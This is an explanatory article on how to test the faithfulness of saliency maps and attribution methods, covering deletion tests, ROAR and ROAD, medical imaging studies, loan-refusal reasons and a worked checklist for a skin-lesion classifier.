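In a deletion test, the tester removes patches of the image from brightest to dimmest on the saliency map and records the model's confidence in its original prediction after each step. If the brightest patches matter most to the prediction, confidence falls quickly, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. Suppose an image has four patches and confidence starts at 0.9. With one map it falls to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and with another to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The curves have average heights of 0.32 and 0.54, so the first map scores better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area is better.

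Two other measures use a single set of features $R$, such as a map's ten brightest patches. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them as follows:

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the class it predicts, $x^R$ is the input with only $R$ left, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without $R$. Sufficiency should be low, because the highlighted features alone should support the prediction. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing those features should lower the score.

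The two measures can rank maps in opposite orders. Suppose a model scores "dog" as $0.6\max(a,b)+0.4c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 if the left eye, right eye and collar, respectively, are visible, and 0 otherwise. One visible eye raises the score as much as two. When both eyes and the collar are visible, the score is 1.

| Highlighted feature | Score with only this feature | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
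|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Collar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The map that highlights the left eye is better by sufficiency, and the map that highlights the collar is better by comprehensiveness.

Infidelity uses the sizes of the scores in a map $\phi$, not just their order:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The tester subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and compares the drop in score that the map predicts, $\phi^\top I$, with the actual drop. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the two, so lower is better. In the example, covering either eye alone leaves the score unchanged, and covering the collar alone lowers it by 0.4. The map $(0,0,0.4)$ predicts these drops exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while SHAP with a baseline of zero gives $(0.3,0.3,0.4)$ and has an infidelity of 0.06. If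 the tester instead covers all three features at once, the score drops by 1. SHAP predicts this exactly, while the other map predicts a drop of only 0.4 and has an infidelity of 0.36. The choice of which features to cover together therefore reverses the ranking, even though the formula, the model and the maps are the same.

### Images unlike any in the training set

A photograph with grey holes looks unlike anything a classifier saw in training, so the classifier's confidence may fall because the picture is strange rather than because important information is missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from about 77 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the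 same way reached about 64 per cent, so the altered photographs still contained most of the useful information.

They therefore proposed ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-scoring 10 to 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour. Then they trained five networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy, which should fall further when the map is better. They also tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried information, using a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until three quarters of the features were gone.

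On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels. An edge filter did as well as these methods or better. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no improvement, but removing the pixels chosen by two of its variants lowered accuracy far more than removing random ones. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores for each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

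Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining has a drawback, because the network whose accuracy they measure is not the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the dog itself, although every training photograph of a dog also contains grass. A map that marks only the dog is correct for this network. But a new network trained with the dogs removed can use the grass, so accuracy stays high and the map scores badly. ROAR therefore tests whether a map finds all the pixels that carry information about the label, which a correct map of a particular network may not do.

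### What the shape of the hole gives away

The holes can also reveal the label. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the tester removes it, and the retrained network predicts the side from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the test gives the good map a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate this leak from the quantity the test should measure. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the shape of the hole and $x'$ the altered picture. $I(x';C)$ is the mutual information between picture and class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. It splits up as

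$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the hole's shape. The third is the information the shape would add for someone who had already seen the picture. If one fixed colour fills the hole, the picture shows exactly where the hole is, so the third term is zero and the test counts all the information leaked by the hole's shape.

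The leak was large on CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the shapes alone, without any pixel values. This network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy for one version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and a little noise. Direct neighbours are weighted 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves a system of linear equations to find all their values at once. To compare the two kinds of filling, Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods in several ways and calculated the rank correlation between the rankings.

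| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels removed first or last, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important pixels removed first or last, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the subtler filling, retraining made so little difference that Rong and colleagues dropped it. Testing a method then took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes, and the test again used the network that the map explains. But higher agreement between tests doesn't prove them right, because they may share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD.

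### Breast scans and four kinds of filling

Most medical studies still replace pixels with simple fillings. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested what difference this makes. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion, and applied seven saliency methods to 116 test scans. In the deletion test, they replaced patches with extreme black, extreme white or the lowest intensity in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's computation instead of replacing its pixels.

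The next table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout is attention rollout weighted by gradients. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over the image, and Grad-SAM weights attention maps by gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
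| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Even the best map is hardly better than a random order when the test uses black patches, but it is far better when the test uses attention masking. A tester who used only black patches could conclude that none of the methods work.

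Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the pixels are filled in, but their figures show this less clearly. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in every column, and HiResCAM comes last among the saliency methods. The top two swap places, but the differences are at most 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlap. The gap between the methods and a random order does change with the filling.

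The classifier was right on only 57 per cent of the scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that a map should describe whatever a model does, good or bad, but a ranking from one weak model on one task may not hold for others. Attention masking works only for transformers. It avoids strange pixel values but doesn't guarantee that the network has learned to handle missing patches.

### Training a model on inputs with gaps

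A developer can make gaps familiar by including them in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this for a language model, Steerling-8B. (One of the colleagues is Julius Adebayo, first author of the 2018 randomization tests.) In training, they hide a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to fill them in. The score of an input word is then the drop in the logit of the output word $y$ when the familiar "hidden" marker replaces input word $i$:

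$$\alpha_i=\ell_y(x)-\ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Validity means that training covered the altered inputs used to define the scores. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance. They argue that ordinary perturbation methods fail validity, and that gradients fail agreement because people usually care about larger changes than a gradient describes. They credit work from 2024 with using the same idea in fine-tuning and extend it to the main phase of training.

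Training the model on images with parts covered makes altered inputs less unusual, but it does not solve the problem of redundant features. In the model $0.6\max(a,b)+0.4c$, each eye still gets a saliency score of 0. The tester calculated these scores by covering one feature at a time, so they match the effect of covering a single feature. Covering both eyes lowers the model's output by 0.6, though the saliency scores imply no change.

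Existing models don't benefit either, unless someone trains them further, which produces a different model. The new training may also change what the map has to explain. For example, a classifier trained on many photographs with the dog hidden may learn to use the grass around it.

### Interventions inside a language model

A tester can also change a model's internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrote the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, as 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and it was right 76 per cent of the time. Then they scored the features by SHAP, Integrated Gradients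 and gradient times input, which all give the same scores for a linear probe when the baseline is an average input.

To measure real effects, the researchers raised 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the model's logit for "wonderful" changed relative to its logit for "awful". The size of the scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects. With signs included, the correlation was −0.054, so the scores didn't show which way a feature pushed the output. The probe's plain weights tracked direction better than size, with correlations of 0.096 for size and 0.410 with signs included.

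When the probe was a small neural network, the three methods' scores differed but still correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. None correlated with the effects at more than 0.28. Xie and Al-Moubayed reasonably conclude that agreement between methods can't replace an intervention.

The low correlations are weaker evidence against the methods themselves, because the scores explain the probe, while the effects are measured on GPT-2's own output. Even a perfect account of the probe would fail this test if GPT-2 used the features differently than the probe does.

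The directional result has a further explanation in the formula. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's score over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, the average is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activation in those sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average in 100 sentences from the training set. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the two averages differ only by chance. If the weight is 2 and the averages are 0.51 and 0.50, the score is 0.02. With 0.49 instead of 0.51 it is −0.02, although raising the feature has the same effect on the probe. The sign of $\Phi_j$ is thus close to random, and a directional correlation near zero is what one would expect even from a method that describes the probe exactly.

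Scores for single sentences don't have this problem. For 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP scores. Among the active features, the directional correlation was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. They also edited sentences and tested whether SHAP identified the features whose activation changed. The AUROC was 0.792 when they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, but 0.520, barely better than guessing, when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They suspect that a deletion changes many features, each too slightly to detect.

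### Accurate about what?

Strange inputs can't explain every disagreement between tests. In the example with the eyes and the collar, we knew the model's score for every input, and the measures still disagreed. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to faithfulness being incompletely specified. An explanation should represent the model's behaviour accurately, but a highlighted eye could mean either that the prediction depends on the eye, which is false here, or that the eye is enough to support the prediction, which is largely true.

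They break each test down into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment gives each of the model's responses a value, and the aggregation combines these values into one number. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

with comparisons $\omega$ drawn from a distribution $\nu$, an assessment $\ell$ and an aggregation $\mathcal A$. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of them look like this:

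| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | Squared error of the predicted drop, with a minus sign | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the highlighted features | Drop in the score | Average (of one value) |
| Insertion | Inputs with more and more of the top features restored | The score itself | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Actual drop, paired with the sum of the map's scores for the set | Correlation |

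They also constructed a model with four features for which three measures each favour a different map. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present, and adding a feature never lowers the score. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each map's top two features.

| Map | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
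| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first map's value for each feature is exactly the drop in score from removing that feature alone. But the map comes last on both of the other measures, because its top two features score only 1 by themselves, while the other two features score 6 together.

Shanklin and colleagues reject two other explanations for such disagreements among these measures. They say the disagreements don't come from rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because all the measures judge an explanation by the model's responses to altered inputs. Nor are the measures imperfect measurements of the same thing, because each calculates a different quantity exactly.

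Their argument works for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but less well for the fillings in the breast MRI study. Black patches, white patches and attention masking are all meant to make a patch absent, so a filling that barely separates good maps from random ones looks like a bad measurement. But Sarpong and Commey point out that "absent" can mean two things, and the two versions of SHAP differ in the same way. Using a blank patch as the reference removes a covered eye entirely, whereas averaging over the values that are plausible given the rest of the input lets the visible eye help fill it in. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of reference may be a matter of meaning in one setting and of measurement in another.

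### Reasons for refusing a loan

Any justification for a test's choices has to come from the setting in which people use the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues work this out for credit. In the United States, a lender who refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for finding these reasons. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. A version of SHAP then divides the difference in score among the factors, and the lender lists the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

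The setting helps determine which reference profile to use. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and should help the applicant see where she fell short. An official example in the rules compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be close to the threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

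The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

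Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't work in every case. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to rank factors in general, along with the justification of the assessment and the aggregation.

This leaves a lender some freedom to choose whichever specification gives the least awkward reasons. Some specifications may still be better than others, but because faithfulness is incomplete, a lender who reports a high faithfulness score has to explain what the score measures and why that suits a refused applicant.

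### Passing without depending on the model

A perturbation test always uses the model's outputs, so its result depends on the model even if the map doesn't. A method that gives the map $(1,0)$ to every network passes a deletion test on the network that recognises dogs by the dog and fails on the one that uses grass. Someone who tested only the first network would see a perfect result from a method that ignores the model. An edge filter can also pass if the classifier relies on edges. In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments, some gradient maps did better in tests on a network when they were computed from a different network.

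Passing a deletion test shows that the highlighted features affected this model's output under the kind of removal the tester used. It shows little about the effect of small changes to the image, which are the subject of the impossibility theorems. Failing doesn't show that the map is independent of the model. A map produced by a random-number generator seeded with the network's weights depends entirely on the model, but it will usually fail.

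A tester can connect the two causal directions by changing what the map is supposed to explain and then repeating the deletion test on the same model. Poolpol and colleagues did something close to this by making a second version of each class-specific method, which averaged its maps over all three classes. With attention masking, averaging raised the area under the deletion curve from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM, close to the 0.512 for a random order, and from 0.336 to 0.409 for Gradient Attention Rollout. The averaged versions also discarded the signs of the gradients, which may account for part of the loss, but much of the success of the best maps in the study seems to have come from the class they explained. For HiResCAM, Grad-SAM and GMAR, another attention-based method, averaging changed the area by less than 0.01.

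## What practitioners can infer from a map

People use saliency maps to debug a model, find out whether it relies on an irrelevant cue, check a single important prediction, and compare models. These uses need different kinds of dependence, so a map can be good enough for one and useless for another.

Studies of people working with saliency maps have had mixed results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 of them. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55 per cent found a benefit, 30 per cent found that maps made people worse at the task, and 70 per cent found no effect. The figures add up to more than 100 because one study can report different results for different conditions or measures. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis. The task seemed to affect the results more than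 the saliency method did.

### Debugging a model

A map is useful for debugging only if it depends on the model, including the layers where the fault might be. Guided Backpropagation, for example, can't reveal a fault in the last layers because its maps barely change when those layers do. Even with a better method, a developer can't infer from sensible-looking maps that the model works.

Müller found the most consistent benefits in tasks of this kind. Professional developers said in interviews that maps helped them form and test hypotheses about a model. But some stopped looking once they had found an apparent fault in a few images, without checking whether it affected the rest of the dataset. In one experiment, maps made people's ratings of a faulty model more realistic when it had learned a spurious correlation, but not when it had been trained on wrong labels or when the researchers had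 reset some of its weights. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by its predicted labels.

A developer also wants to know which images a model will get wrong. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers, and half also saw LRP maps of those examples. Participants with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time and participants without maps 55.1 per cent. The difference is less than one photograph in 14 and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71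 per cent, but participants didn't know the proportion.

Participants found the network's mistakes especially hard to predict. Combining the results with and without maps, they were right 79 per cent of the time when the network correctly detected the animal, but only 47 per cent when it detected an animal that wasn't there and 37 per cent when it missed one. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about types of error, partly because the set included no photographs in which the network correctly detected no animal.

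### Detecting an irrelevant cue

To detect a shortcut, a developer needs a map whose scores for the cue depend on whether the model uses it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and they added it to only one class of the training images. They then checked that the network relied on the cue by calculating a spurious score:

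$$\Pr\big[\text{prediction with the cue added}=j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without it}\neq j\big]$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays that the network had assigned to other classes moves 90 of them into class $j$, the score is 0.9. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those with scores below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

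The next table shows how closely the maps of tagged pictures matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, as measured by SSIM. The match should be close for the spurious networks and poor for the normal ones.

| Pictures and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, spurious | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
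| Dogs, spurious | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the ideal better for the networks that didn't rely on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can raise false alarms. The table may exaggerate the problem, because the ideal map is almost entirely blank and any map with large blank areas will partly match it. The normal networks may also have responded to the tag a little without this affecting the spurious score, which counts only changes in the predicted class. Still, a developer can't infer that a model relies on a tag just because the map highlights it.

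The developer can infer even less when a map doesn't highlight a tag. If she doesn't know about the tag, she may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of such pictures from spurious and normal networks, and concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. Those lower scores are weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But noise or a new random seed can produce differences just as large, and the developer has no normal network for comparison. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps failed to reveal it even in pictures that contained it, with matches of only 0.13 to 0.21 on hand X-rays.

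*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues. But it compares networks that learned a spurious cue with networks that didn't, so it doesn't show what a person would notice given only one network.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about spurious cues but not the other. When the classifier relied on such a cue, the median rating in both groups was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The only median below 3 was a 2 from warned participants who used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "tag".

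Adebayo and colleagues count the maps as ineffective because people didn't reject the faulty classifier, while Müller counts the same result as a benefit because the ratings fell. The maps apparently made people more cautious, but not cautious enough. Maps are more useful for confirming a suspicion that a classifier relies on a visible cue. This works only if the picture contains the cue and the map explains the class that the cue appeared with in training.

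### Checking one high-stakes prediction

To check one diagnosis, a doctor needs a map that depends on how the model responds to that particular scan and diagnosis. Changing the highlighted regions should also change the output. If the map marks the lesion, she still can't infer that the diagnosis is right. The model may rely on something else, as *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) points out, or it may rely on the lesion and misjudge it.

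Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explanations as a way to justify their decisions, and argues that such methods aren't reliable enough for that in general. Müller's review supports her. In several studies, maps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. They usually didn't help medical experts classify images, and in one study they led experts to diagnose disease in normal images. Where maps did help people classify images, they helped only when the model was right, and the doctor doesn't know whether it is.

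*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared the brightest point of Grad-CAM maps with outlines of 520 findings on chest X-rays. The point fell inside the outline for 57.5 per cent of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer. Radiologists marking a single point hit 88.8 per cent. At another hospital, the DenseNet's maps hit 96 per cent of enlarged hearts, but a heart fills so much of the picture that even a random point would often hit it. To account for this, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* scores maps against chance.

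A miss may come from the classifier rather than the map, but either way the doctor can't treat the bright point as the location of the disease. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged five maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. None of them agreed that the maps were specific, and most complained of highlights that were too broad or in the wrong place. The study is very small, but its participants are the kind of people who might use such maps.

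Poolpol and colleagues recommend measuring how a map relates to the model's output before interpreting the map clinically. Karimi and colleagues urge practitioners to review other evidence before making a final decision instead of taking an explanation at face value. For a scan, that evidence could be the model's error rate on similar patients or a reading by a second doctor who hasn't seen the map.

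### Comparing models

Someone comparing two models needs maps that differ only when the model functions differ. She can't infer that the model with better-looking maps is better, or that two models with similar maps work alike. In the chest X-ray study, the DenseNet's maps hit the findings more often than the vision transformer's. The DenseNet may rely more on signs of disease, but part of the gap may come from the method, because Grad-CAM has to treat a transformer's image patches as cells of a grid.

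Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for cases where two saliency methods disagree, and it can be adapted for two models. The practitioner first checks that both maps explain the same kind of output and score features of the same size, then compares their baselines and what they count as a missing feature. Finally, the practitioner estimates each map's approximation error by rerunning the method with more steps or samples. A disagreement is worth interpreting only if it remains after these checks.

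When comparing two models, one should also check that their maps differ more than maps from two training runs of the same model do. If two runs of one model produce maps with a rank correlation of 0.60, a correlation of 0.55 with another model's maps is weak evidence that the models work differently.

### Six checks on one classifier

Suppose a classifier labels photographs of skin as melanoma (a skin cancer), harmless mole or wart. Many of the melanoma photographs in the training set include a ruler, because doctors measured the moles that worried them. For one melanoma, an Integrated Gradients map highlights the edge of the mole and part of the ruler. The developer wants to know what she can conclude from the map.

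A practitioner can start by comparing the map with the output of an edge filter on the same photograph. If the two are very different, the map isn't just an edge drawing, though it could still be some other pattern unrelated to the model. If they are nearly the same, she can't use the map's appearance as evidence that it reflects the model, but that isn't yet a reason to discard the method, because the classifier may rely on edges.

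She then randomizes the weights, first in the last layer and then in every layer, and measures the change in the map by signed and unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the overlap of the brightest tenth of pixels. For reference, she multiplies the photograph by random numbers and compares the result with the original map using the same measures, because Integrated Gradients keeps an object's outline even with random weights. She should use cluttered photographs, since any network may react mostly to a lone mole on plain skin. A clear change shows that the weights affect the map, but not that the bright pixels matter. If the map changes only when she randomizes the lower layers, she can't use it to explain the choice between melanoma and wart. If it hardly changes even with all the weights randomized, she can't use it to debug what the network learned. When the measures disagree, she should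 use the one closest to how people will read the map, such as the overlap if they look only at the brightest spots.

The third check is to switch the target class. On a photograph that shows a melanoma and a wart side by side, the map for "wart" should move to the wart. This would show that the map depends on the class it explains, but a map that stays where it was can't show why the classifier chose one class over the other. The check needs at least three classes if the maps explain probabilities and ignore signs. With only two, the probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites and their unsigned maps are identical, however good the method is.

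Next, she retrains the classifier with, say, five new seeds and compares the maps on photographs that all the networks classify the same way. Stable maps suggest that her conclusion will hold after the next retraining, but not that it is correct, because an edge filter ignores the network and so would be just as stable. If the maps vary, each may still be right about its own network, but her conclusion applies only to the one she examined.

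To test whether the method can reveal a shortcut, she plants one by adding a blue sticker to every melanoma photograph in a copy of the training set and training a network on it. She also trains a control network on a copy with the sticker on half the photographs in each class. Then she adds the sticker to new photographs and confirms that it changes the first network's output and hardly changes the control's. If the maps mark the sticker for the first network but not for the control, the method can detect a small, visible cue in this kind of network. This result doesn't extend to a diffuse cue such as lighting, which she would need to test by planting a colour cast. She can't conclude anything from an unmarked ruler if the maps miss the sticker for the first network, or from a marked ruler if they also mark the sticker for the control.

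Finally, she edits the photograph. She replaces the ruler with realistic skin and, in a separate copy, does the same to an equally large patch of ordinary skin for comparison. If the melanoma probability falls from 0.92 to 0.41 without the ruler but only to 0.90 in the comparison, the ruler affected this prediction. She would have to repeat this on many photographs before concluding that the classifier generally relies on rulers. If the probability doesn't fall, either the ruler doesn't matter or something else makes up for it, such as a doctor's pen marks around the mole. Removing both would help distinguish these possibilities.

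Only this last check directly tests whether the ruler affects the prediction, and she could have done it without a map if she already suspected the ruler.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution. The right-hand column shows how the developer might fill it in.

| What to report | Skin classifier |
|---|---|
| Model, training and the output explained | ResNet-50, its training photographs, melanoma probability |
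| Size of the features and treatment of the scores for display | Single pixels, signs removed, brightest 1 per cent clipped |
| Baseline or reference | Blurred copy of the photograph |
| What counts as an absent feature, or how the method alters inputs | Each pixel takes its blurred value |
| Path or sampling design | Straight line from the blurred copy |
| Mathematical properties that hold or fail | Complete, but a score needn't predict the effect of a small change |
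| Approximation effort, randomness and uncertainty | 200 steps, no random sampling, sum of scores within 1 per cent of the change in output |
| Results of sanity checks | Similarity after randomizing the weights, by each measure |
| Measure of faithfulness or stability | Drop in output after replacing the bright region, and how she replaced it |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Blurred baseline favours fine detail |

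A study can complete every item on the checklist and still have a poor map, but the checklist makes it harder to hide a convenient choice. For example, a reader who knows that the developer removed the signs from the map's values can tell that the bright ruler might have lowered the melanoma score.

### Maps as hypotheses, and explanations built into the model

The best argument for continuing to use maps is that they are a quick way to generate hypotheses. A gradient map takes one backward pass, and a developer who tests every hypothesis by editing the image loses little when most of them are wrong. One hypothesis that held up was that the horse classifier relied on a source tag.

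Maps can narrow a developer's search for what the network responds to. When Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to, 84 per cent of the features named by those who saw maps were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw none. The maps drew attention away from general properties such as colour and background. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing the photographs at random and by testing lighting, blur and colour separately, whatever the maps show.

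The alternative is a model that computes its answer from the explanation. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first scores concepts that people have chosen, then calculates the class from those scores alone. Suppose the melanoma score is twice the asymmetry of the mole plus three times the irregularity of its border. If asymmetry is 0.8 and irregularity is 0.5, they contribute 1.6 and 1.5 to a score of 3.1. Setting asymmetry to 0 lowers the score to exactly 1.5. Because the model computes the score only from these concepts, the explanation can't misstate how the score was computed, as a saliency map can.

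A model that predicts from labeled concepts, such as "irregular border", is especially valuable for single high-stakes predictions. A doctor can look at the border, decide that it is regular, correct the value and see how the prediction changes. But people have to choose and label the concepts, and the model loses any useful information the concepts leave out. An ordinary network still has to compute "irregular border" from the pixels, and it could learn to respond to a ruler in the image. To rule that out, the developer would have to run the same checks on the concept score.
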